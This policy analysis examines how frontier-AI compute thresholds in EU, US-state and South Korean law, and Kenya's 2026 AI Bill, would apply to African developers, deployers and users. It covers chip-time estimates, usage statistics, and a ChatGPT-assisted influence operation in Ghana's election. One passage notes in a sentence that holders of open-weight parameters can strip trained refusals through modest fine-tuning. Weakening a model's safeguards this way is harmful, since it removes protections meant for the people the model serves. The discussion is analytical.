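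New York's law is more explicit about where it applies. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's compute and revenue figures almost word for word, but covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Deploying a model means making it available for someone else to use, so a company with no office in New York can fall under the law by serving customers there. A covered company must report a critical incident within 72 hours, and a large developer must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs before it operates in the state. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

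The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both state laws face federal opposition. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, because that would take Congress or a court.

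South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The science ministry sets the threshold for "high-performance AI" at 10²⁶ FLOP (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). Companies whose systems exceed it may have to maintain a risk management plan throughout the system's life, protect its users and report the results to the ministry. The Act covers systems outside the country if they affect Korean users or the Korean market. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year, according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, so ordinary enforcement is unlikely before late January 2027.

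A foreign company with no Korean office must also appoint a local representative if it is big enough, a rule that an African legislature could copy. According to the US International Trade Administration, the main tests are total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI-service revenue of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or a million average daily users in Korea. Meeting any one of them is enough. None of them measures training compute, so a company can need a representative without having trained a frontier model. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* complains that the thresholds exempt all but the largest technology companies. But those are the companies that train frontier models, and officials expected the rule to cover OpenAI and Google, as The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported in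 2025.

| Law | Training compute | What connects a developer to the place | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models, 10²⁵ for systemic risk | Placing the model on the EU market | Commission enforcing since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Not stated | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Developing, deploying or operating the model at least partly in the state | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
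| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | Effect on Korean users or the Korean market | In force, with a grace period |

Step 4 is therefore true only in its narrow sense. No African company is known to have trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, so an African copy of these thresholds would bind no company based on the continent. It could still bind the American and Chinese companies whose models Africans use, if the legislature also copied the EU's or South Korea's rule on scope. The argument depends on regulators having authority only over developers that train models in their territory, but none of the four laws has that limit.

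### Where location still matters

As worded, New York's law would cover a company that trained a frontier model in the state, even if it offered the model only elsewhere. The EU Act, by contrast, excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. However, a provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a training run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

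The EU AI Act's rules for deployers also depend mainly on location. They cover organisations in the EU, and organisations elsewhere only if people in the EU use the system's output. A Kenyan bank that scores Kenyan borrowers would be outside the Act, whoever made the model.

Location matters most in rules for hardware, such as the American reporting requirements for large data centres that Belfield listed in 2024. An African government that adopted a similar rule would have few sites to apply it to. The irrelevance argument is therefore much stronger against laws of this type than against the four in the table. It is likely to weaken, though, because the planned AI sites in Morocco and South Africa would give their governments data centres to inspect.

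### How long African chips would take to reach the thresholds

The time a group of chips needs to reach a threshold is the threshold divided by the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed that a training run achieves. The last figure is well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. A reasonable assumption is 40%. For the 2,000 GPUs in Cape Town, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each:

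2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

At this speed the site would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 35 hours, 10²⁵ in about 145 days and 10²⁶ in about four years.

A speed of 10¹⁵ is roughly that of an H100. Tredger does not say which chip the site uses, and speeds vary widely between chips. An A100 runs at about a third of the H100's speed, though a recently opened site is unlikely to rely on a chip from 2020. Nvidia's B300, which other companies plan to install in South Africa, has an advertised speed of at least 9 × 10¹⁵ for low-precision arithmetic. A real training run would probably be much slower, so the B300 row below is a best case.

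| Chips | Assumed speed of each (FLOP per second) | Time to 10²³ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 A100s | 3.12 × 10¹⁴ | 4.6 days | 1.3 years | 13 years |
| 2,000 H100s | 10¹⁵ | 35 hours | 145 days | 4 years |
| 2,000 B300s | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 4 hours | 16 days | 161 days |
| 40,000 H100s (Cassava's goal for 2030) | 10¹⁵ | 1.7 hours | 7 days | 72 days |
| 200,000 H100s (the Casablanca plan) | 10¹⁵ | 21 minutes | 35 hours | 14 days |

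These times assume that one customer uses every chip day and night, and that the network between the chips is good enough for a single large job. Cape Town's chips serve many customers. Even so, the EU's lower threshold is within easy reach of African hardware. Morocco's Toubkal computer, with about 20 A100s and 12 H100s, could reach 10²³ FLOP in a little over five months. A well-funded developer could take a model past the EU's upper threshold in Cape Town in less than half a year. The American and Korean threshold of 10²⁶ is out of reach there unless the chips are very new, since the run would otherwise take four years and developers spend only months on one.

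Reaching a threshold does not put a model at the frontier, because the largest training runs keep growing while the legal threshold stays fixed. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 (released in 2023) with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU's upper threshold of 10²⁵. If the largest runs passed 10²⁶ in 2025 and have kept growing fourfold a year, those of 2026 use about 40 times that threshold. A developer that began a four-year run in Cape Town today would finish in late 2030 with a model of 10²⁶ FLOP. Belfield thinks a run 2,000 times as large, at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, will be possible by then.

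Models trained in Africa might therefore pass a legal threshold long before any African company competes with OpenAI. A law that copied the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ could one day apply to a Moroccan or South African developer whose model was years behind the best. A threshold of 10²⁶ would exempt that developer for longer.

### When fine-tuning makes an African company a provider

Many African organisations adapt models that others have trained, so the EU's rule on modification is more likely to affect them than the thresholds themselves. The Commission treats a company as the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes this as a presumption. The Commission decides each case on whether the company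 has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than one-third of the compute used to train the original model. Meta's 35 million GPU-hours for Llama 3 come to about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the assumptions used above. A company in Cape Town would need all 2,000 chips for eight months to use a third as much adapting the model. The rule is easier to trigger with a small model. If the original took just over 10²³ FLOP, a start-up could pass one-third of that in about four months on a single server with eight H100s.

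Companies that modify a model often can't find out how much compute the original developer used. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives fixed figures that are easier to apply: one-third of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models and one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk. A company adapting a systemic-risk model at the Cape Town site would reach the second figure in seven weeks and become the provider of a new systemic-risk model.

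Passing the test has no effect under EU law while the company offers the modified model only in Africa. Once it offers the model in the EU, it becomes a foreign provider and needs an authorised representative there, unless the open-source exemption covers it. Its other duties are usually light because they are limited to the modification, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The company has to document what it changed and what new data it used, but not the original model. However, a company that modifies a model with systemic risk heavily enough has to meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to the Institute's overview. That would be a serious burden for a start-up in Nairobi or Kampala, though few start-ups could afford the compute that triggers it.

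A company below the one-third threshold can still have duties in Europe. If the Nairobi start-up sold its farming advice tool there, it would be the provider of an AI system and would have whatever duties the Act sets for that kind of system. The developer of the underlying model would keep the duties for the model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* stresses that these roles are separate and that both companies can have obligations for the same product.

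PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the original developer stays responsible for the model unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. If it has, the model duties would presumably pass to an African company that took the model into Europe anyway. A start-up with European customers should therefore check the model's licence for such an exclusion before worrying about its own compute.

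### Objections to thresholds, and what they mean for importing countries

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so dangerous models may fall below a fixed threshold. DeepSeek's V3 competed with leading American models when it came out. At a little over $2 per GPU-hour, the $5.6 million that the company reported for the official training run would have bought about 2.7 million hours, or roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than half the EU's upper threshold. The Cape Town site could do that much computation in two months.

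Defenders reply that lawmakers can change the threshold. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend it when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The Commission can also designate a smaller model individually, which none of the other three laws clearly allows. These are good answers if officials act quickly, but officials also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Belfield expects thresholds to rise so that they still cover only a few frontier systems, whereas more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower them. To choose, a legislature must decide whether it wants to regulate the most advanced models of the day or any model above a certain level of danger.

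A country that imports AI models has more reason to care how dangerous a model is than how it ranks against other models. Small, efficient open-weight models are cheap to run on the modest hardware that African companies have, so models below the compute threshold may spread faster in Africa than those above it. A government that copied a foreign threshold would also have to keep copying its updates.

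Distillation raises a similar problem. A developer can train a small model on a large model's outputs, giving it much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models, as the law firm Jones Walker describes, but the final definition, which follows California's, does not mention them. One reply is that the law still covers the large model, so its developer has to look for dangerous abilities before anyone can distil them. That works less well if a different company in another country makes the small model. An African regulator could find that a local bank or ministry runs a distilled model to which no country's threshold duties apply.

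A developer can also make a model more capable after training by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Training compute then understates what the model can do for a customer who pays for more inference. California and New York partly address this by counting reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that developers use to teach models to reason at length, toward their thresholds. Regulators could also require developers to test models with ample inference compute. An importing country has little means of measuring how much compute each answer took, since most of the inference for its users takes place abroad.

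*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, calls South Korea's compute threshold a blunt obligation and prefers oversight based on how systems perform instead. The usual defence of compute thresholds is that a developer knows the compute figure before training and the performance only afterwards. That matters mainly to a government that wants to intervene before or during a training run. A country that only imports models usually gets them after their developers have finished training and testing them. It also can't check a compute figure against the records of a data centre on another continent, so it would depend on the developer's word or on a foreign regulator. Test results are more useful to it, and California already makes large developers publish summaries of their test results when they release a frontier model.

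## How frontier models reach African users

When a country imports a frontier model, the model itself usually stays in a data centre abroad. People send it text and get text back, which requires a phone and a connection but no GPU. Iluobe and Selvan describe Africa as largely a consumer of frontier AI rather than a producer. The shortage of chips does little to limit that consumption.

### One request from a phone in Nairobi

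Suppose a grain trader in Nairobi uses a messaging app to ask a local start-up's farming advice tool whether maize harvested in the rain is safe to store. The tool runs on a closed frontier model that the start-up rents from an American developer.

The phone encrypts the message and sends it over a Kenyan mobile network to the messaging company, which passes it to the start-up's server. A program there adds the earlier messages in the conversation and standing instructions, known as a system prompt, such as to answer in simple Swahili and discuss only farming. The program then sends everything to the developer, along with a secret key that identifies the start-up's account.

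The developer's software checks the key and may use a smaller model to screen the text for forbidden requests. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the GPUs calculate which token is likely to come next. They add a token to the text and repeat the calculation until the answer is complete. Another filter may check the answer before it goes back to Nairobi by the same route.

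Five companies have a hand in this exchange, and only two of them are Kenyan.

| Company | What it controls | What it can record | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile operator (Kenya) | The connection | Which service the phone contacts, but not the text | Access to a service, for all its customers |
| Messaging company (usually American) | The chat channel | At least who writes to whom, and when | The start-up's business account |
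| Start-up (Kenya) | The system prompt, extra filters and choice of model | Every question and answer | One customer's access, or the whole tool |
| Cloud company (usually American) | The servers and chips | Depends on its contract with the developer | The servers |
| Developer (American) | The parameters and the main safeguards | The text it receives, for as long as its terms allow | The start-up's account, or the model itself |

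If the trader used the developer's own app instead, no company in Kenya would have a record of the conversation. Even with the start-up involved, Kenya has limited control. The start-up can make its tool stricter, but it can't inspect the model's parameters. When the developer retires a version or changes its safeguards, the start-up has to accept the change or find another supplier.

The Kenyan government has direct authority over the start-up and the mobile operator. It could order operators to block the developer's service, much as Tanzania blocked the social network X in May 2025 after cyberattacks on government accounts. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) mentions that case. But a block cuts off every business that relies on the service, and people who know how to disguise their location can get round it.

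Obtaining records from abroad is even harder. In INTERPOL's survey of African member countries, 89% named cross-border cooperation as the biggest barrier to successful investigations. Police lack clear legal channels for requesting data even from Meta and TikTok. The survey did not cover AI developers, but a Kenyan detective who wanted a chatbot's logs would probably face the same obstacles.

### Open-weight models on local servers

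A Nairobi hospital that wanted to keep patients' details on site could download an open-weight model and run it on its own server. The hospital would hold the parameters and the logs, and would decide when to shut the model down. The developer would not see how staff used the model and could not stop them from using it. A licence might forbid certain uses, but the developer would have to discover a breach before it could sue.

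The hospital would also control the safeguards. A downloaded model keeps the refusals that its developer trained into it, but anyone who has the parameters can weaken them with modest further training. The downloaded model also lacks any filter that runs on the developer's servers. In 2023, Abungu and colleagues argued that laws in the global south could affect catastrophic risk, partly because people there could fine-tune powerful open models into dangerous ones. They named India, Singapore and Brazil as countries likely to be influential, but none in Africa.

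The main hardware requirement for running a model is enough memory to hold its parameters, which usually take up two bytes each, or less after compression. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, which a good gaming computer can supply, or 4 gigabytes at half a byte each, which fits on a laptop. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each it needs 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the eight 80-gigabyte H100s in a standard server can hold. The 12 H100s in Morocco's Toubkal computer have about 960 gigabytes in total, so they could just about run V3, but they would need about 26 years to repeat its official training run.

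An African institution can run a model it could never have trained. Cassava's service for Nvidia's Nemotron models combines features of open and closed models. The weights are open, but customers reach the models over a network, so Cassava can log their use and cut them off. Nvidia has no such control over copies it has already released. An African regulator could inspect Cassava's service on site, which it can't do with a closed model hosted in Virginia.

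### How many people use them

The broadest comparison of countries is Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which starts from anonymised records of activity on Microsoft's platforms, then adjusts for how many people in each country have a suitable device and how many rely on phones. News outlets have highlighted the African results, as in TechCentral and Reframed's *South Africa’s AI adoption is outpacing the continent*.

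| Place | Share of people aged 15 to 64 using generative AI, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| South Africa | 23.1% |
| Namibia and Botswana | about 15% each |
| Egypt | 14.8% |
| Nigeria | 10.1% |
| Ghana | 10.1% |
| Kenya | 8.7% |
| Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia | below 8% each |
| *Global South* | *15.4%* |
| *World* | *17.8%* |
| *Global North* | *27.5%* |

South Africa ranks 46th of the 147 economies where Microsoft measures AI use. The share of working-age Kenyans who use AI is rising slowly, from 7.8% in the first half of 2025 to 8.1% in the second half, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya leads AI use in East Africa, but still below global average*, and then to 8.7%. Nigeria would rank above South Africa by number of users. It has roughly 130 million people of working age, so its 10.1% share would be about 13 million users, compared with about 10 million in South Africa and 3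 million in Kenya.

These figures are less certain than they look. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft uses the regional average for countries where it has too little data to make a direct estimate. This affects many countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Nigeria and Ghana have exactly the same share, and Namibia and Botswana nearly the same, which may be a coincidence or a sign that Microsoft did not measure all of them separately.

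Another well-known figure for Kenya, more than ten times higher, comes from a survey by the research company GWI. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that 97.5% of the country's online adults said they had used at least one AI tool in the past month, compared with 81.2% globally. Reframed concludes that GWI and Microsoft count different things, since GWI's percentage leaves out everyone who is offline.

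That can explain only part of the gap. If both figures were right and used the same definition of use, at most about 9% of working-age Kenyans would be online, and the true share is much higher. The rest probably comes from differences in what counts as an AI tool and in who answers online surveys. Microsoft may also undercount use in Kenya because most people there go online by phone. Kenya's true rate is likely above 8.7%, but the 97.5% figure is almost no help in estimating use among Kenyans in general.

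GWI counted any AI tool, and Microsoft counts any generative AI product, so neither measures the use of frontier models specifically. The most popular chatbots come from frontier developers, but people on free plans often get a smaller model than the developer's best.

By the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of the world's working-age people used AI, with 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's latest release. Microsoft describes the divide as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed since early 2025, with the rate of use in the North about 1.8 times that in the South.

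Microsoft attributes the divide to electricity, internet connections and digital skills, and does not list local data centres among the causes. Internet connections seem to matter a great deal. By Microsoft's figures, about 90% of people in the Global North have internet access, compared with 66% in the Global South. AI use is 1.8 times as common in the North as in the South, but about 1.3 times as common among people with internet access.

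Within Africa, too, AI use does not closely follow hardware. South Africa leads in both, but Nigeria and Kenya have the second and third most data centres on the continent, and their people use generative AI less than Egyptians do. Namibia and Botswana have little computing infrastructure, yet if Microsoft's figures for them are sound, their people also use generative AI much more than Nigerians and Kenyans do.

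A foreign developer can change how Africans use AI without installing anything in Africa. In South Korea, the share of people using AI rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025. Microsoft links this rise to the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. The multilingual test Microsoft uses to track such improvements includes Swahili and Yoruba. A model fluent in these languages could quickly attract many new users, some of whom would encounter safeguards that work less well in their language than in English.

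Governments also encourage AI use. In June 2026, Kenya expanded a partnership with Microsoft to offer training in AI and digital skills in all 47 of its counties (Whitehead 2026, *Kenya Expands Microsoft Partnership to Scale AI and Digital Skills Training*). The agreement covers training rather than deploying models in government, but through it the Kenyan state helps spread products that are safety-tested elsewhere.

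None of this use counts towards a legal compute threshold. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two operations per parameter for each token it processes. A hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time would therefore need the following for a 500-token answer:

2 × 10¹¹ × 500 = 10¹⁴ FLOP

If 3 million Kenyans each asked ten such questions a day, they would take about nine years to use 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's upper threshold. Models that reason at length before answering use perhaps ten times as much compute. Even so, millions of people can come to depend on a model while using very little compute compared with its training.

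### ChatGPT and Ghana's 2024 election

In February 2025 OpenAI reported an attempt to influence Ghana's December 2024 presidential election. According to *Covert influence operation* (2025), a group of accounts had used ChatGPT to write material that praised Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia and attacked his opponent, the former president John Mahama. OpenAI linked the accounts to DigitSol, a company with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates, and banned them before the vote.

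The operators ran a website called Empowering Ghana, which posed as a youth initiative but gave a street address in Australia. They used ChatGPT to write articles for the site and many of the posts on its social media pages. They also asked it for batches of short comments, such as 30 praising one of Bawumia's policies. A single account would then post all 30 under one Empowering Ghana post to make it look popular.

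Few real people seem to have noticed the campaign. Its Instagram page had about 900,000 followers, but 54% of them also followed the same account about Australian legislation, so most were probably fake. The campaign had 1,535 followers on X. OpenAI rated the operation's impact in the second of six categories, meaning that it appeared on several platforms with no sign that real people had widely shared it. Mahama won the election.

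The campaign needed no chips in Ghana. OpenAI, in the United States, had logs showing that the comments were written in batches and could close the accounts, while Ghanaian officials could see only the finished posts. After the ban, the website and its pages kept publishing until the day after the election. The operators may have stockpiled text or switched to another tool, but OpenAI does not say which.

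The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists what may be a second operation, a network of 171 automated accounts that reportedly began posting AI-generated messages supporting Bawumia in February 2024. Some spread disinformation about Mahama. It is unclear from the entry who ran the network.

The Ghanaian case is weaker evidence that rules for the most capable models would help. A small open-weight model running on a laptop could easily have written the operators' comments, which were four or five words long. Axios, covering the same batch of OpenAI findings, warned that people running such campaigns may move to open-source tools on their own machines as those tools improve. Developers would then have no logs to check or accounts to close.

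### AI in African cybercrime

Fraud affects far more people than that campaign did, but the most quoted figure about it is misleading. INTERPOL (2026) announced in a press release of 3 August 2026 that AI was enabling 55% of reported cybercrimes across Africa, and the underlying assessment also describes the figure as a share of cases. But the figure comes from a survey that asked countries how often they saw AI in cybercrime, with answers ranging from "never" to "frequently".

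INTERPOL sent the survey to 49 African member countries, and 36 replied. Of those, 47% said they saw AI in cybercrime "occasionally" and 8% "frequently", for a total of 55%. These percentages almost certainly represent 17 and three countries, or 20 altogether. The total would count a country where police had noticed AI in a handful of cases the same as one where they saw it every day.

The answers also depend on whether investigators can recognise AI use. The survey found that only 22% of digital forensic units have a working knowledge of AI-driven threats. Investigators might not realise that a chatbot produced a well-written phishing email, or might blame AI for one that a person wrote. INTERPOL calls 55% a dramatic increase on previous years but gives no earlier figure.

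The financial figures have similar problems. Reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and identified victims from 35,000 to 87,000. INTERPOL, which takes the loss figures from a Microsoft publication, attributes the rise in victims mainly to scams that use AI, stolen login details and automated deception. The average loss was about $5,500 per victim in both years, so the rise in losses reflects the rise in identified victims. AI could explain that rise, since it makes it easy to write to many people at once, but better reporting or more police operations would have the same effect on the numbers. Elsewhere the assessment estimates direct damage in 2025 at $5 billion or more, about ten times the reported losses.

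Individual cases are more convincing evidence of harm from AI in Africa. In Uganda, criminals circulated a fake video of a prominent public figure to promote an investment scheme, and victims lost more than $2 million before the authorities stepped in. The assessment does not name the tool used to make the video, and specialised software for cloning faces and voices can produce such videos without a frontier model.

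INTERPOL is less careful with PromptLock, a ransomware program that uses generative AI to write its own malicious code as it runs. It describes PromptLock as an emerging strain in one passage, but in another it concedes that the program is an academic concept and predicts that criminals will soon use something similar. PromptLock therefore belongs with the projected harms for now.

The assessment therefore supports only part of the case for frontier rules. African police encounter crimes that involve AI, and nothing suggests that the criminals depended on African data centres. But the survey did not distinguish frontier models from other AI, so it can't show how much of this crime stricter rules for frontier developers would prevent.

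### The case that more capable models will matter more

The fullest argument that frontier AI development concerns Africa is mainly about future systems. In their 2024 paper for a Canadian think tank, Abungu and colleagues considered "highly capable AI", meaning systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people. They expected such systems within five to ten years, and thought current models could cause milder versions of the same problems.

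Of their arguments, the economic one depends least on what happens inside Africa. Many countries of the global south compete on cheap labour, and foreign companies send them call-centre and IT work. If a company in London can automate that work, it has less reason to pay people in Nairobi to do it. Robots could later do the same to manufacturing. Kenyans could lose jobs this way even if nobody in Kenya used a chatbot, and the profits would go mostly to the countries that own the technology.

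Some of the forecast capabilities have arrived early. Microsoft describes coding tools that carry out multi-step software projects with little human help. The expected job losses are harder to find. Employment of software developers in the United States rose 8.5% in 2025, which Microsoft tentatively attributes to cheaper software increasing demand. This figure covers only one profession in one rich country, and an outsourced worker in Nairobi may be easier to cut than an employee in Seattle, but it is a reason to treat the economic forecast as uncertain.

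Abungu and colleagues argue that governments and armed groups in the global south can get advanced AI weapons without building them. Some researchers have argued that these groups will have little access to such weapons because they lack the knowledge and computing resources, an objection that closely resembles the irrelevance argument. But foreign powers already supply factions in African wars, and several have been accused of sending drones and other weapons to the two sides in Sudan. Armed groups can also adapt commercial products or buy from smugglers, and prices tend to fall.

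This is a good reply to the claim about access, but its relevance to frontier models is less clear, because a drone that recognises targets may run on a small, specialised system. Their warning that future general-purpose models could guide non-experts through making a biological weapon is more relevant. That risk would come from the kind of model that frontier rules cover, and anyone with an internet connection could seek such help.

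They also expect capable AI to strengthen repressive governments. Automated agents could continuously watch, censor and threaten dissidents at little cost. Researchers have already warned about AI surveillance of journalists, activists and politicians in countries including Uganda and Zimbabwe. Weak courts and missing or poorly enforced privacy laws make such abuse harder to stop. The government itself often deploys these systems, so a duty on the model's developer might protect citizens better than a rule that government officials would have to enforce.

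Abungu and colleagues offer weaker evidence on manipulation. Surveys find that people in developing countries trust AI more than people in rich ones do, and the adult literacy rate in sub-Saharan Africa was 66% in 2020, compared with 89% worldwide. They infer that people there would be easier for a persuasive model to manipulate. But one of the main surveys covered Brazil, China, India and South Africa, which leaves out most of Africa, and the evidence that education helps people resist manipulation comes from studies of misinformation rather than chatbots. Abungu and colleagues also fear that models built in rich countries will further marginalize other cultures.

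The last of their six risks is that developers may fail to make very capable systems act in line with human values. They note that nobody has a foolproof method for this and that the worst outcomes include human extinction. This risk is the most speculative of the six and the least tied to geography, because people in an African country would be exposed to such a failure even if their government kept every frontier model off its networks.

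## What African bills and strategies ask of model developers

When Kenya published its Artificial Intelligence Bill in February 2026, no African country had a law dedicated to AI and 16 of 55 had a national strategy, according to NTV Kenya's *Nyamu proposes Bill to regulate AI, with Sh5m fine for offenders*. Strategies impose no duties on anyone, so leaving frontier developers out of one reveals little. Kenya's bill is better evidence of whether lawmakers meant to regulate companies such as OpenAI, because a bill has to define whom it binds.

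### What Kenya's bill would require

Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator, sponsored the bill, and the Senate gave it a first reading on 2 April. iAfrica reported that on 6 February the High Court had issued an order on an urgent petition arguing that Kenya's lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened fundamental rights. The bill would create an independent Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, who could enter premises, demand records, summon witnesses and order companies to comply. A committee of officials and outside experts would advise the Commissioner.

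Some press accounts describe a different bill. *Senate Introduces an AI Bill That Proposes an AI Commissioner* (Ngugi, 2026) also describes an AI Authority that would set standards and run a testing programme for start-ups. A later article by Ngugi mentions fines set as a percentage of turnover. The text that the Kenyan law firm Oraro published with its comments contains neither the Authority nor these fines, and it gives the standard-setting and the testing programme to the Commissioner.

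The bill's broad definition of AI clearly includes ChatGPT. It covers any machine-based system that, with some degree of autonomy, infers outputs such as predictions, content or decisions from its inputs.

The Kenyan bill's definitions of provider and deployer closely follow the EU's AI Act. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, while a deployer uses one under its own authority for more than private purposes. Unlike the EU's definition of a provider, the bill's mentions only AI systems, not general-purpose models. The bill defines "generative artificial intelligence" mainly to define synthetic media, its term for deepfakes and similar content. It has no category for general-purpose or frontier models and no compute threshold.

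Clause 25 sorts AI systems into four classes instead:

- **Unacceptable risk** covers systems that pose severe threats. The bill prohibits them.
- **High risk** covers systems used in critical sectors, including healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. Most of the bill's duties concern this class.
- **Limited risk** covers systems with moderate risks.
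- **Minimal risk** covers systems with negligible risks.

The Commissioner would classify systems, and the minister for information and communications technology would set out the categories in regulations. Ngugi reports that the bill bans certain uses, such as ranking citizens by their behaviour, but the bill's text names no banned use. Oraro asked for a definition of each tier because vague categories could confuse companies. EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) notes that most of the practical detail would come later, in regulations and guidance.

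The bill has two tests for high risk, which would apply differently to frontier models. Clause 25 classifies a system by the sector in which it is used, so a general-purpose model has no risk class of its own until a hospital or bank uses it. Clause 2 defines a high-risk system as one that poses significant risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or societal welfare. Under that definition, the Commissioner could classify a frontier model as high-risk because of its capabilities, before any Kenyan company had built a product on it.

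The regulations would have had to settle which test took precedence. They might also have added a class for general-purpose models, since clause 25 says the categories must "include" the four, which leaves room for others. Kenya could then have adopted a compute threshold without amending the law. This is a generous reading of the clause, and a developer would probably have challenged such a regulation in court.

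Under clause 26, a provider or deployer of a high-risk system has to:

- assess its risks and its effect on human rights before deployment, and reduce the risks, including through human oversight;
- make its decisions transparent, traceable and explainable;
- keep records of data inputs, training datasets, outputs and performance for at least five years;
- comply with Kenya's Data Protection Act;
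- take measures to make it robust, accurate and secure against cyberattacks;
- obtain explicit consent before the system generates or manipulates someone's image, voice or likeness, and label the result as AI-generated.

Providers of high-risk systems must also send the Commissioner annual compliance reports. Clause 26 applies the consent and labelling rule only to high-risk systems, although iAfrica's summary gives the impression that it applies to any tool that can imitate a face or voice. A general image generator, the kind of tool most likely to produce a political deepfake, might therefore not be covered unless the regulations classed it as high-risk.

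Several duties apply to systems of every class. Clause 28 requires providers and deployers to tell users a system's purpose, its limits, how far it automates decisions and what they have done about bias. This goes further than Ngugi's account, in which a simple chatbot would only have to tell people they are talking to a machine. Clause 32 requires anyone who designs or deploys AI to make it enhance human capabilities rather than replace them. Clause 33 requires a provider or deployer whose system is likely to affect employment to assess how many jobs it might displace and offer remedies such as retraining.

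These duties overlap little with frontier regulation. None requires a developer to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, to publish a safety framework, or to report serious incidents. The cybersecurity duty might cover the theft of a model's parameters. The risk assessment comes closest to a frontier rule, but it is better suited to evaluating a finished system in a particular setting, such as checking whether a credit-scoring tool treats applicants fairly.

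### Who would pay the fines

The heaviest penalty is a fine of up to five million shillings, two years in prison, or both. It applies to deploying a prohibited system, deploying a high-risk system without the required risk assessment, failing to assess job losses, and distributing harmful deepfakes, among other offences. Failing to make the disclosures in clause 28 carries a fine of up to one million shillings or six months in prison. If a company commits an offence, any director or officer who knew of it and did not exercise due diligence is also guilty.

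The fine of five million shillings is roughly $38,000 at about 130 shillings to the dollar, less than the estimated $60,000 Cassava spends to install one GPU. A frontier developer would hardly notice the fine, and an executive in San Francisco would have little to fear from it or the prison term. But the fine could ruin the founder of a small company in Nairobi, for whom the prison term is also a real threat. The bill would also let the Commissioner impose administrative fines, in amounts to be set by regulations.

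The wording of the offences also seems to reach Kenyan companies more readily than foreign developers. The two offences most relevant to dangerous AI apply to a person who "deploys" a system or, for prohibited systems, "operates" one. A foreign developer that only supplied the underlying model could argue that its Kenyan customer deployed the system.

The penalties clause also cites the wrong section. Clause 35 creates the offences, but the penalties apply to a person who commits an offence "under section 34", which is about public bodies and creates no offences. Courts tend to read criminal provisions strictly, so the Senate would have needed to correct the reference before passing the bill.

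### The hospital and its foreign model

Latif considers the lack of any provision on foundation models the bill's most important structural gap. A Kenyan company that builds on a foreign language model has duties under the bill, but the company that made the model has none. According to Latif, that leaves the quality of the training data, the values built into the model and the profits from its use in Kenya outside the law.

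Latif gives the example of a Kenyan hospital whose diagnostic tool depends on a foreign developer's model, delivered through a foreign cloud company. If an error in the tool injures a patient, Latif writes, the bill makes the Kenyan deployer liable but not the model's developer. Applying the bill's definitions to each party gives a slightly more complicated result.

| Party | Likely role under the bill | Main duties |
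|---|---|---|
| Foreign model developer | Possibly a provider, if the model counts as an AI system that it markets in Kenya | Disclosure to users; the high-risk duties only if the model itself is high-risk |
| Cloud company | Probably none | None |
| Kenyan technology company | Provider, if it sells the tool under its own name | All the high-risk duties, annual reports and disclosure |
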